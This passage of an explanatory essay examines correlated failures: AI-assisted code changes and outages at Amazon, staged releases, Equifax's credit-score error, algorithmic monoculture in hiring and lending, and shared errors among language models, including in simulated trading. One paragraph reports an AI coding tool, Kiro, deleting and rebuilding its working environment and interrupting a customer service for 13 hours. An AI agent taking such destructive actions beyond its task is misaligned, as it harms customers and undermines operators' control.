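Let p be the probability that a change contains a serious fault, s the share of customers it reaches, R the number of orders customers normally place per hour, and T the number of hours before staff reverse it. If affected customers cannot order at all, the expected loss is

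p × s × R × T

Suppose AI assistance doubles p, but staff find the fault when the AI-assisted change has reached only 1% of customers. The expected loss from that change is a fiftieth of the loss from a human's change that reaches every customer for the same time. A firm that checks only AI-assisted changes would leave the larger expected loss in place.

The loss also depended on how long the outage lasted. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders over six hours, or about 1.05 million an hour. At that rate, even if staff had ended the outage after 15 minutes, Amazon would have lost about 260,000 orders, more than twice the loss on 2 March.

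An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, also depended on how much one change was allowed to affect. In December 2025, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. This interrupted a cost calculator for customers in mainland China for 13 hours. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees said the tool had the same permissions as a human operator and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

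If Amazon's explanation is right, tighter permissions would have protected the service against people as well as AI. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, took a similar view in a blog post in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes him as saying that an AI agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. The December incident supports giving agents fewer permissions than their operators, since Kiro already had an operator's permissions.

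### Two reviews and a 90-day reset

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews of it before deployment, and the systems would also face stricter automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, described the aim as "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop, according to documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg cites.

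The Financial Times also reported that, under Treadwell's briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial and the report of the reset could both be accurate, because a rule requiring two reviews for every change to a critical system is not specific to AI. But the denial conflicts with the report of senior approval, unless Treadwell proposed that rule and Amazon never adopted it.

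A second reviewer is well suited to catching an occasional slip, such as a mistyped setting, because the reviewer is unlikely to make the same one. Wrong advice from a shared tool is harder to catch because every engineer who asks the same question may receive it, and so may the reviewer. Suppose reviewers miss a tenth of ordinary slips. If 100 engineers each make a different slip, about 10 faulty changes get through. Now suppose 100 engineers follow the same wrong advice, and half of their reviewers check it by asking the tool, which repeats it. Those 50 reviewers approve all 50 faulty changes, and the other 50 reviewers still miss a tenth of theirs, so about 55 get through.

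The outdated wiki could have misled engineers without any AI. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date or an unfamiliar system name, which an AI tool's summary may leave out. An AI reviewer might not help, because it might read the same wiki, and even separately written AI programs can share faults.

| Measure | One engineer's slip | Wrong advice that reaches many engineers |
|---|---|---|
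| Second reviewer | Catches most slips | Catches fewer if the reviewer relies on the same source |
| Written record of each change | Helps staff find and reverse it | Can reveal that several faults followed the same advice |
| Automated check against the live system | Catches the faults it tests for | Works equally well, because it does not rely on the wiki |
| Correcting the wiki | No effect | Removes the cause for everyone |
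| Narrower permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage from each change |

Senior approval falls somewhere between these measures. A senior engineer may remember that a procedure has changed when neither the tool nor a junior colleague has that information. But experienced people are scarce, and AI tools increase the number of changes they would have to read. If they are overloaded, they can end up approving changes without checking them properly. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, although Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

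### How staged release works

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a small share of machines or for a small share of customers, and wait. If error rates stay normal, they extend the change further. If not, they restore the old version. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, explains that this reduces a fault's "blast radius" but does not make the fault less likely. He adds that waiting is useful only if a person or monitoring system is looking for trouble.

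Amazon had recommended the method for years. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) announced a detailed description by Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer. Releases start on a single machine, which Amazon calls the "one-box" stage, then move through groups of regions in waves of increasing size. According to the software company Graphite, Amazon usually waits at least an hour after a one-box stage, 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and two to four hours after each later wave. The process can take most of a week.

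According to its guidance, AWS also avoids changing more than one "availability zone" in a region at a time. These zones are separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. If engineers changed them all at once, one fault could disable both the service and its backup, as a fault in shared software did on Ariane 5.

Amazon would have lost far fewer orders to a fault like that of 5 March in a staged release. If the first stage had covered 1% of customers and staff had reversed the change after an hour, it would have lost about 10,500 orders instead of 6.3 million. If the first stage had covered 5% and staff had taken six hours, it would have lost 315,000. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the change of 5 March went through any stages.

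Staged release is particularly effective against systematic errors because they will show up on the first few machines, provided the conditions that cause them occur there. Rarer faults take more traffic to detect. Amazon's releases can require a minimum number of requests before they continue, and Liguori gives 100 as an example. If a fault affects every request, the first one will reveal it. If it affects one request in 100, the chance of at least one failure in 100 requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, and engineers would need about 3,000 requests to raise it to 95%.

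The machines still running the old version also provide a comparison, because they handle similar requests. Knight Capital's partial update also left old and new code running side by side, but this was accidental and nothing compared the two.

### Faults that staging misses

Many firms release changes to their programs in stages but don't do the same for their configuration, the settings and data files that the programs read. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025 after configuration changes spread across its network almost instantly. The December outage affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). In November, a change to database permissions produced duplicate rows in a file used to detect bots. The file grew too large for the program that read it, and the program crashed.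 Any other copy of the program that received the file would have crashed too.

Firms that stage their rollouts can still have outages. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes internet traffic, was down for eight and a half hours despite a staged rollout and a saved copy of its last good settings. paddo explains that valid customer settings had passed through two versions of the control system, and the combination triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions at once.

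Some faults appear too late to show up in the small first stage of a release. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, including an instruction to write less that it had tested for several weeks without finding a problem. Showing that instruction to 5% of users for six hours would probably not have revealed the fault either. Other changes, such as sending money or deleting a database column, cannot be reversed. For these, a small first stage limits the number of mistakes but does not undo them.

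### After the 90 days

If the reset began in the week of the meeting, it ended in early June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published results, so there is no public evidence whether it extended the two-review rule or had fewer outages. A useful report would give the number of serious incidents per thousand changes before and after the reset, with separate figures for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon changed how it judges its engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo published on 27 October, Terkowitz (2026) told them that the company should measure long-term outcomes. Some teams had instead counted code changes or the amount of text that AI tools processed, measures that Terkowitz calls "deeply flawed". Dropping them as targets could help prevent outages, because engineers who get credit for making many changes have less reason to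 check each one carefully. But Terkowitz also urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that an AWS team recently took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

Cloudflare has published more about its own repairs. Its plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", required engineers to release configuration changes in stages with automatic reversal, as they already did for software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete. Cloudflare (2026) explained that engineers had caused another outage on 20 February while replacing a risky manual process with an automated one as part of the same plan.

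## Shared suppliers: wrong credit scores and repeated rejections

A wrong credit score looks like any other score, so it is harder to notice than Amazon's outages, which stopped customers from buying anything. For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus in the United States, sold wrong scores to many lenders. Each lender decided for itself whom to accept, but the same error could affect a borrower's application to each of them.

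### Equifax's fixed date

A credit bureau keeps records of people's borrowing and summarises each record in attributes, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring model, such as one of FICO's, combines the attributes into a score. In a January 2025 consent order, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), an American regulator, found that Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. After that, the server calculated some date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one.

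This kind of fault can raise or lower scores. Suppose the fixed date was 1 January 2022 and a model penalises late payments in the previous 24 months. A borrower who was last late in February 2020 should have been free of the penalty by mid-March 2022, but the server would still have applied it. A borrower who was first late in February 2022 might have escaped the penalty, because the late payment came after the fixed date.

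Equifax's public statements in August 2022 and the CFPB's order describe the damage differently.

| | Equifax, August 2022 | CFPB, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A "coding issue" on an old server | "Test code" in a live system |
| End of the error | 6 April | 8 April |
| People affected | Fewer than 300,000 had scores that moved by 25 points or more | Over 600,000 had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 or more |
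| Harm to borrowers | A "small number" may have received a different decision | Thousands may have received offers on worse terms |

The figures are compatible because Equifax (2022) counted both rises and falls in scores, while the CFPB counted only falls. If both cover the same people, as many as 160,000 scores rose by 25 points or more, and lenders took more risk on those borrowers than they realised. The statements about harm may also be compatible, since a lender can approve a loan but charge more for it. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the error affected millions of people and that JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally were among the lenders that received wrong scores. Equifax did not confirm this.

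Equifax sent lenders corrected scores, and sent corrected attributes to lenders that used them to calculate their own scores. But it made its public statement on 2 August, almost four months after the fix. In a second statement two days later, Equifax (2022) advised people who thought the error had affected a decision to contact the lender.

The CFPB's order requires Equifax to review any system change likely to have a material effect on consumers' files or reports, and to monitor the results of its changes. Equifax also had to pay a $15 million penalty, which covered other violations too, including poor handling of consumers' disputes. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), Equifax consented to the order without admitting wrongdoing.

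A simple test might have caught the fault before release. Equifax could have scored the same sample of files with the old and new code and compared the results. Any difference would have been a warning, unless engineers had meant the change to alter scores.

### Why a second application might not help

A borrower who thinks a bank has made a mistake can normally try another bank. This helps most if the second bank's mistakes are independent of the first's, but they are not independent if both banks rely on the same wrong credit score.

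Lenders did not all use Equifax's data in the same way, so a second application helped some borrowers more than others.

| What the second lender used | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| The same Equifax score | Recurs, though a lender with a lower cutoff might still approve the loan |
| Its own model, with Equifax's attributes | Can recur, because the model's inputs are wrong |
| A score from another bureau | Does not recur |
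| Scores from several bureaus, with income and savings | May recur, but has less influence on the decision |

In the second row, a lender has paid for its own model but still makes the same error as its competitors because they share a data source. Getting data from a different source would have helped.

Borrowers also had little chance of finding the error. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) explains that American law lets people dispute mistakes in their credit files. But Equifax's error did not change the files, so a borrower who checked theirs would have found nothing to dispute. A lender that bought scores from two bureaus had a better chance, because it could have seen the gap between the two scores widen for many applicants after 17 March.

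### Home Depot's customer profiles

Retailers also buy information about people from outside suppliers. *Data Depot* (Nguyen, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University, Columbia Law School and Northeastern University, examines the profiles that the American home improvement chain Home Depot held on ten customers. The customers had used their privacy rights to request the profiles in 2025.

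Six of the profiles included a guess at the customer's occupation. Four of these guesses were completely wrong and two were partly wrong. One profile grouped a college student with middle-aged renters with children, and put the student, who had one roommate, in a household of six. Another listed more than 20 additional phone numbers, 10 email addresses and 12 postal addresses, all of them wrong. Home Depot gave confidence ratings for some of its guesses, but the ratings were unreliable, since it rated one unmarried customer "extremely likely" to be married.

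Ten volunteers are too few to show that the errors are widespread, although a notice from NYU Tandon, *What Happens If Data-Driven Pricing Gets It Wrong*, refers to "widespread errors". Northeastern University's *Data Depot* page says that the study was not meant to measure how common the errors are. Even if the six occupations had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 39% of such guesses being right.

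Home Depot obtained data for the demographic information and inferences in its profiles from unnamed third parties. If a data broker supplied a wrong occupation, other companies that bought the same record would have the same error. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but they could by asking the same ten people to request their profiles from several retailers. If the errors matched, the retailers probably had a common source.

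Nguyen and colleagues do not allege that Home Depot used the profiles to set prices or make credit decisions. The company told Northeastern Global News (2026) that it believes in being "good stewards" of customer information.

### Ten candidates and three firms

Algorithmic monoculture can do harm that no firm can detect from its own error rate. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give an example in which three firms assess ten excellent candidates and each firm wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%.

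| | All firms reject the same two | Each firm rejects a different two |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each firm | 20% | 20% |
| Candidates with no offer | 2 | 0 |
| Candidates with two offers | 0 | 6 |
| Candidates with three offers | 8 | 4 |

The firms make 24 offers in both cases, but the outcomes are not equally good because a candidate gains much more from a first offer than from a third. An auditor who examined each firm separately would rate them the same in both cases. Toups and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and propose measuring such failures across all the firms a person deals with.

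They applied this measure to an existing audit of nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The audit ran from 2020 to 2022 and tested three services on each of three tasks. It used eleven datasets in total, and the table shows one for each task.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
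|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

*The rates under independence are calculations from the published error rates.*

In all eleven datasets, the three services were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Hard cases must explain some of this, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that all three services got wrong.

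Better models did little to help the people whom every service failed. When a service improved from one year to the next, on average 10% of its newly correct answers were in cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. Amazon's service corrected 303 errors in the WAIMAI data between 2020 and 2021, and at least one rival was already right in every case.

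These services are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. A second part of the work, on photographs of skin conditions, compares the independence of models and people. Certified dermatologists were right together or wrong together even more often than the models were. But only the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin. Patients with darker skin therefore had less to gain from a second model than patients with lighter skin did, a disadvantage they did not face with a second doctor.

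### Three million job applicants

Several of the same researchers later studied records of real hiring decisions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants through pymetrics, a company whose online games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed.

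For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because each position received about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

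Some applicants met rejection everywhere they applied.

| Positions applied to | Rejected for all of them | Rough expectation if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

*The last column assumes that every position rejects 41.8% of applicants. The figure for four positions comes from an interview with the researchers.*

The last column is only a rough guide because positions differed in how many applicants they rejected. Bommasani and colleagues' own benchmark supports the same conclusion. Applicants would each need to submit 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

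The pattern has at least three possible causes. First, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was certain to be rejected by the others using the same model. Second, employers with different models still used much of the same data, because all positions used 12 of the same games and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, that random error carried over into every application they made during that time. Third, some applicants may have been less suited to most of the jobs, in which case their repeated rejections were not mistakes.

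The records do not show who would have done the job well, so we cannot use them to separate these causes. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if every applicant had applied for every position, at least one model would have recommended each applicant, though not necessarily the right model.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of rejection by every firm was very close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the algorithms made a difference, but the comparison is imperfect. Researchers who write applications for an experiment usually keep qualifications similar, which removes one of the main reasons real applicants face repeated rejection. In *Q&A*, an interview by Smith (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the hiring study, says the study contains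 no causal evidence.

Most people in the data applied for only one pymetrics position, so repeated rejection affected a minority. Applicants could also apply to employers that did not use pymetrics, and the records do not show whether they found work there.

### Racial disparities that the average hides

American regulators judge adverse impact partly by the four-fifths rule. A selection process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold.

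But the rule applies to each job, and averages across jobs can hide large differences. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first job's model recommends 70 from A and 50 from B, while the second's recommends 50 from A and 70 from B. Each group gets 120 recommendations in total, but the ratio in each job is 0.71, which fails the rule.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, corrected for the number of tests, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Popular jobs were over-represented among the positions with adverse impact, so 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants' went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the figures for all applicants may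 differ.

The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games measure is correlated with race. She also points out that the models learned from each firm's existing employees, who may not have been diverse. She advises employers to check whom an algorithm screens out for each position rather than rely on a vendor's overall audit.

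### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Even firms that care only about the quality of their staff can lose from monoculture, as the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021. In their model, as summarised by Hedden and Raghavan (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. Under some plausible assumptions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own.

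To see how this can happen, suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. An algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first when it is right and last when it is wrong. Each firm's own algorithm is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the shared algorithm is right 90% of the time.

| Algorithms used | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that either firm does |
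|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 48% and 48% | 96% |
| One uses the shared algorithm, one its own | 54% and 44% | 98% |
| Both use the shared algorithm | 45% and 45% | 90% |

If your competitor uses its own algorithm, you raise your chance from 48% to 54% by switching to the shared one. If your competitor has already switched, you raise it from 44% to 45%. Both firms therefore switch, and each one's chance falls from 48% to 45%. This happens because the second firm used to have a good chance of finding a candidate whom the first had missed, but now repeats the first firm's mistake.

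The best outcome in the table occurs when the two firms use different algorithms, so the better algorithm is not itself the problem. But neither firm has a reason to keep the less accurate one.

### Whether monoculture shuts more people out

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg studied a larger market, in a model that Hedden and Raghavan also describe. In the model, many firms have the same number of jobs each, and there are more candidates than jobs. Each score a candidate receives is their true value plus a random error. When every firm has its own algorithm, a candidate gets a job if their highest score passes a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1. Adding firms does not bring this improvement when they all share one algorithm.

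Some applicants nevertheless gain from monoculture. If many independent algorithms would hire only the best applicants, a weaker applicant who gets a job through the shared algorithm's errors is better off under monoculture. Successful applicants can also choose the job they like most, because every firm sees the same score and applies the same cutoff, so anyone who passes at one firm passes at all of them. Peng and Garg observe that people who send more applications tend to get better matches when algorithms differ, but not when all firms share one. Monoculture therefore removes an advantage held by people with the time and money to apply widely.

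Hedden and Raghavan go further and reject the common objection that monoculture excludes more people. Raghavan helped prove the result about shared algorithms, and both accept that firms lose information when they all use one algorithm of ordinary quality. But they argue that if there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Rejection by one firm also doesn't always mean rejection by the next, since the first firm's runner-up may be the best candidate left when the second firm hires.

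They also do not think that monoculture is necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. It seems much less likely that 90 different algorithms would all rank a group last than that a single one would, but people can miss out in other ways when algorithms differ. For example, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second may get no job if each algorithm ranks a different candidate first. Which system is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and using a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and correct. The pymetrics study supports this last point, because one vendor's records let researchers test hundreds of positions at once.

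The example of the ten candidates also assumes that firms are willing to fill more jobs when they make different mistakes, since all ten candidates can then find work instead of only eight. Hedden and Raghavan say there is no reason to expect this in a labour market. That seems right for most hiring, at least over a period long enough for firms to fill their vacancies.

Lending differs from hiring because a bank can usually lend to everyone who passes its test. When Equifax's error lowered a borrower's score, the loan did not necessarily go to somebody else. The number of people refused everywhere can therefore rise when lenders share an error, so the objection is stronger in lending. Even in hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, a coding error still harms a good candidate who loses a job to a weaker one.

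The hiring study counts people whom algorithms screened out, not people without jobs, so it does not contradict Hedden and Raghavan. The researchers disagree about how much screening matters in itself. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, argues that applicants have had a real chance only if a person considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to most applicants unless it changes who gets the job.

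They suggest that firms could keep most of the benefits of variety by combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, but are unsure whether this is practical. Combining algorithms would not have helped against Equifax's error if all of them had taken their inputs from Equifax. The number of vendors is also a poor measure of diversity if their models make similar mistakes, as language models from different developers often do.

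### Randomising some decisions

Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson proposed in 2024 that organisations introduce some randomness when they use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. According to Hedden and Raghavan, this proposal draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something that cannot be divided should have equal chances of receiving it. When claims are unequal, Broome would still give people with weaker claims some chance, in proportion to the strength of their claims. Creel favours having each firm randomise separately when it screens job applications.

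The effect is easiest to calculate for loans. In a hypothetical case, five lenders buy the same credit score. There are 1,000 applicants just above the cutoff, of whom 6% would default, and 1,000 just below it, of whom 10% would. With a strict cutoff, every lender approves the first group and refuses the second, including the 900 people who would have repaid. If each lender instead drew lots for these applicants, it could approve 80% of those just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below.

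| | Strict cutoff | Separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Likely defaulters among each lender's 1,000 approvals | 60 | 68 |
| Chance of at least one approval from five lenders, just above the cutoff | 100% | 99.97% |
| The same, just below the cutoff | 0% | 67% |

About 600 of the 900 good borrowers below the cutoff now have at least one approval. But each lender's decisions are less accurate, because it approves eight additional likely defaulters per 1,000. Accuracy falls quickly if lenders extend the lottery to applicants with much lower scores, because more of them would default. A narrow lottery reduces accuracy less, but it doesn't help people whose scores are so wrong that they fall far below the range.

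Each lender must also run its own lottery. If Equifax drew one random number for each applicant and sold the result to all five lenders, a borrower just below the cutoff would have a 20% chance of being approved by all five and an 80% chance of being refused by all five.

Randomising also makes decisions less consistent. Two people with identical files can get different answers from the same lender, and an applicant may reasonably ask why. Kahneman and colleagues criticised this kind of variation among asylum judges, although a lottery at least has published odds and cannot favour anyone. Lotteries also reward persistence, since a borrower who can make only one application has a 20% chance of approval, compared with 67% for one who can make several. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires randomising. They say that Broome gives no argument for a lottery among people with unequal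 claims, and that it may be fairer to choose those with the strongest claims.

A more practical reason to randomise is that lenders and employers can learn about people they would otherwise refuse. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. A lender that did the same could find that some people with low scores repay as reliably as people with much higher ones, which would be evidence that the scores were wrong. This would take months, so the lender would still need a faster check, such as a second bureau's score, to catch an error that lasts three weeks.

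## Trading by language models

A shared error can grow in a market because traders' orders move the prices that everyone else faces. If many traders sell a share for the same mistaken reason, its price falls, and funds that made no mistake lose money on it. Some of those funds may then have to sell as well. By contrast, when five lenders refuse a borrower because of one wrong credit score, their refusals don't change the borrower's ability to repay.

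Several research groups have tested whether language models would make such episodes more likely. People and much simpler models have already caused them, most clearly in August 2007.

### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several "quant" hedge funds, which picked American shares by statistical rules, lost far more than they had allowed for in their risk models. The press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month, and Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The funds were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others (borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less), so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. The S&P 500 index rose on both of the first two days of heavy losses.

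Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best, on the theory that part of the move will reverse. The table shows its returns at two levels of leverage (the total value of a fund's positions divided by its own capital).

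| Date | Return at 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage of 8:1 was realistic by then. As more money went into such strategies, the average daily return at 2:1 leverage had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund needed nearly 8:1 to match its 1998 return.

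Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on American mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares it had owned, and its purchases raised the prices of those it had sold short. Other funds with the same positions lost money and reduced those positions too, which moved prices further. The rebound on Friday supports this account, because prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if the strategy had stopped working.

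The funds could not wait because they were leveraged. Suppose a fund has $25 million of capital, $100 million of shares and $100 million of short positions. The three days of losses cost it $6.85 million, which raises its leverage from 8:1 to about 11:1. To get back to 8:1, it must close about $55 million of positions, which causes losses for every fund that holds the same ones. It then gains less from Friday's rebound and ends the four days down about 10%, compared with about 4% if it had kept all its positions.

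The funds held similar positions partly because they had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Many also used risk models from the same few vendors, much as lenders bought scores from Equifax. But their forecasts were not necessarily wrong. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and selling short every share with an even one. If one large fund suddenly abandoned it, all the others using it would lose money, whether or not the strategy had any merit. The funds' shared mistake was to estimate risk from past price movements, which did not include the effect of many similar funds selling at once.

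Khandani and Lo call the episode "not new at all" and compare it with the stock market crash of 1987, the collapse of internet shares in 2000 and the Dutch tulip crash of 1637. Crowding therefore does not require artificial intelligence, or even computers. To show that language models add to the danger, researchers would have to find that the models crowd more often or more tightly than the people and programs they replace.

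The evidence about 2007 is indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) ran simulations using records of individual transactions. The results suggested a short burst of forced selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others are selling also withdrew, which left fewer buyers for the funds' shares.

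### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies can share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens among more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took only the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Using only those questions prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right.

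| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

*Chance is lower on the first leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.*

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on the second. A Google model and a model from Writer, a much smaller company, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

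More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the HELM questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, coming from the same company added 7, and sharing a basic design added 8. A firm that buys its second model from another supplier therefore gains some independence, but less if both models are very accurate.

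Some of this agreement comes from the questions. The chance figures assume that wrong options are equally tempting, but examiners deliberately include plausible ones, which would attract people too. Some answer keys are also wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked as sharing an error, so bad keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

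The agreement still matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others' answers and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. It often overrated models from its own company by more.

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

Traders have no answer key and must also decide how much to buy or sell. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each trade into two parts. Suppose a share costs $100 and a model has a signal that it is worth $120. The corrective part of the model's order depends on the $20 gap and pushes the price towards the share's value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a habit of following recent price rises or of selling after an analyst's gloomy comment.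 If models have the same habits, their non-corrective parts do not fully cancel out, however many models are added, as in the averaging formula.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five responses from each model to each scenario and fitted a straight line relating each model's trades to the gap. They treated the part of the trades that the line did not explain as non-corrective, and calculated the correlation between these remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

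The correlation rose with the two models' average capability, whether measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam, or by Elo ratings from users who compare models' answers. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging many models could not reduce this variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By the same formula, averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

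The floor of 0.010 covers all shared behaviour, including behaviour that isn't mistaken. The scenarios included price trends and analysts' views, so two models that both reacted sensibly to an analyst would have correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that non-corrective trades can be well reasoned. Counting such trades as errors would require knowing which reactions lose money.

The experiment also does not show directly that better models raise the floor. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, and better models might have a higher correlation but a lower variance. If the correlation doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues discuss both effects but report a single floor for the whole group of models.

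The finding about providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, but report testing seven. Whichever model they left out, only three of the 21 pairs had both models from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, did find an effect. The result for capability also depends on only seven models, because each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

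### Simulated markets with sound and false information

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share for 100 rounds to see how such behaviour affects prices. They set the share's true value at 100, raised it to 120 in round 33 and cut it to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model. The copies were given a noisy signal of the true value, the current and recent prices, and their own cash and holdings. The rest were noise traders, programs that bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales.

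As model traders replaced noise traders, prices stayed closer to the true value. The table shows the results with no noise traders left.

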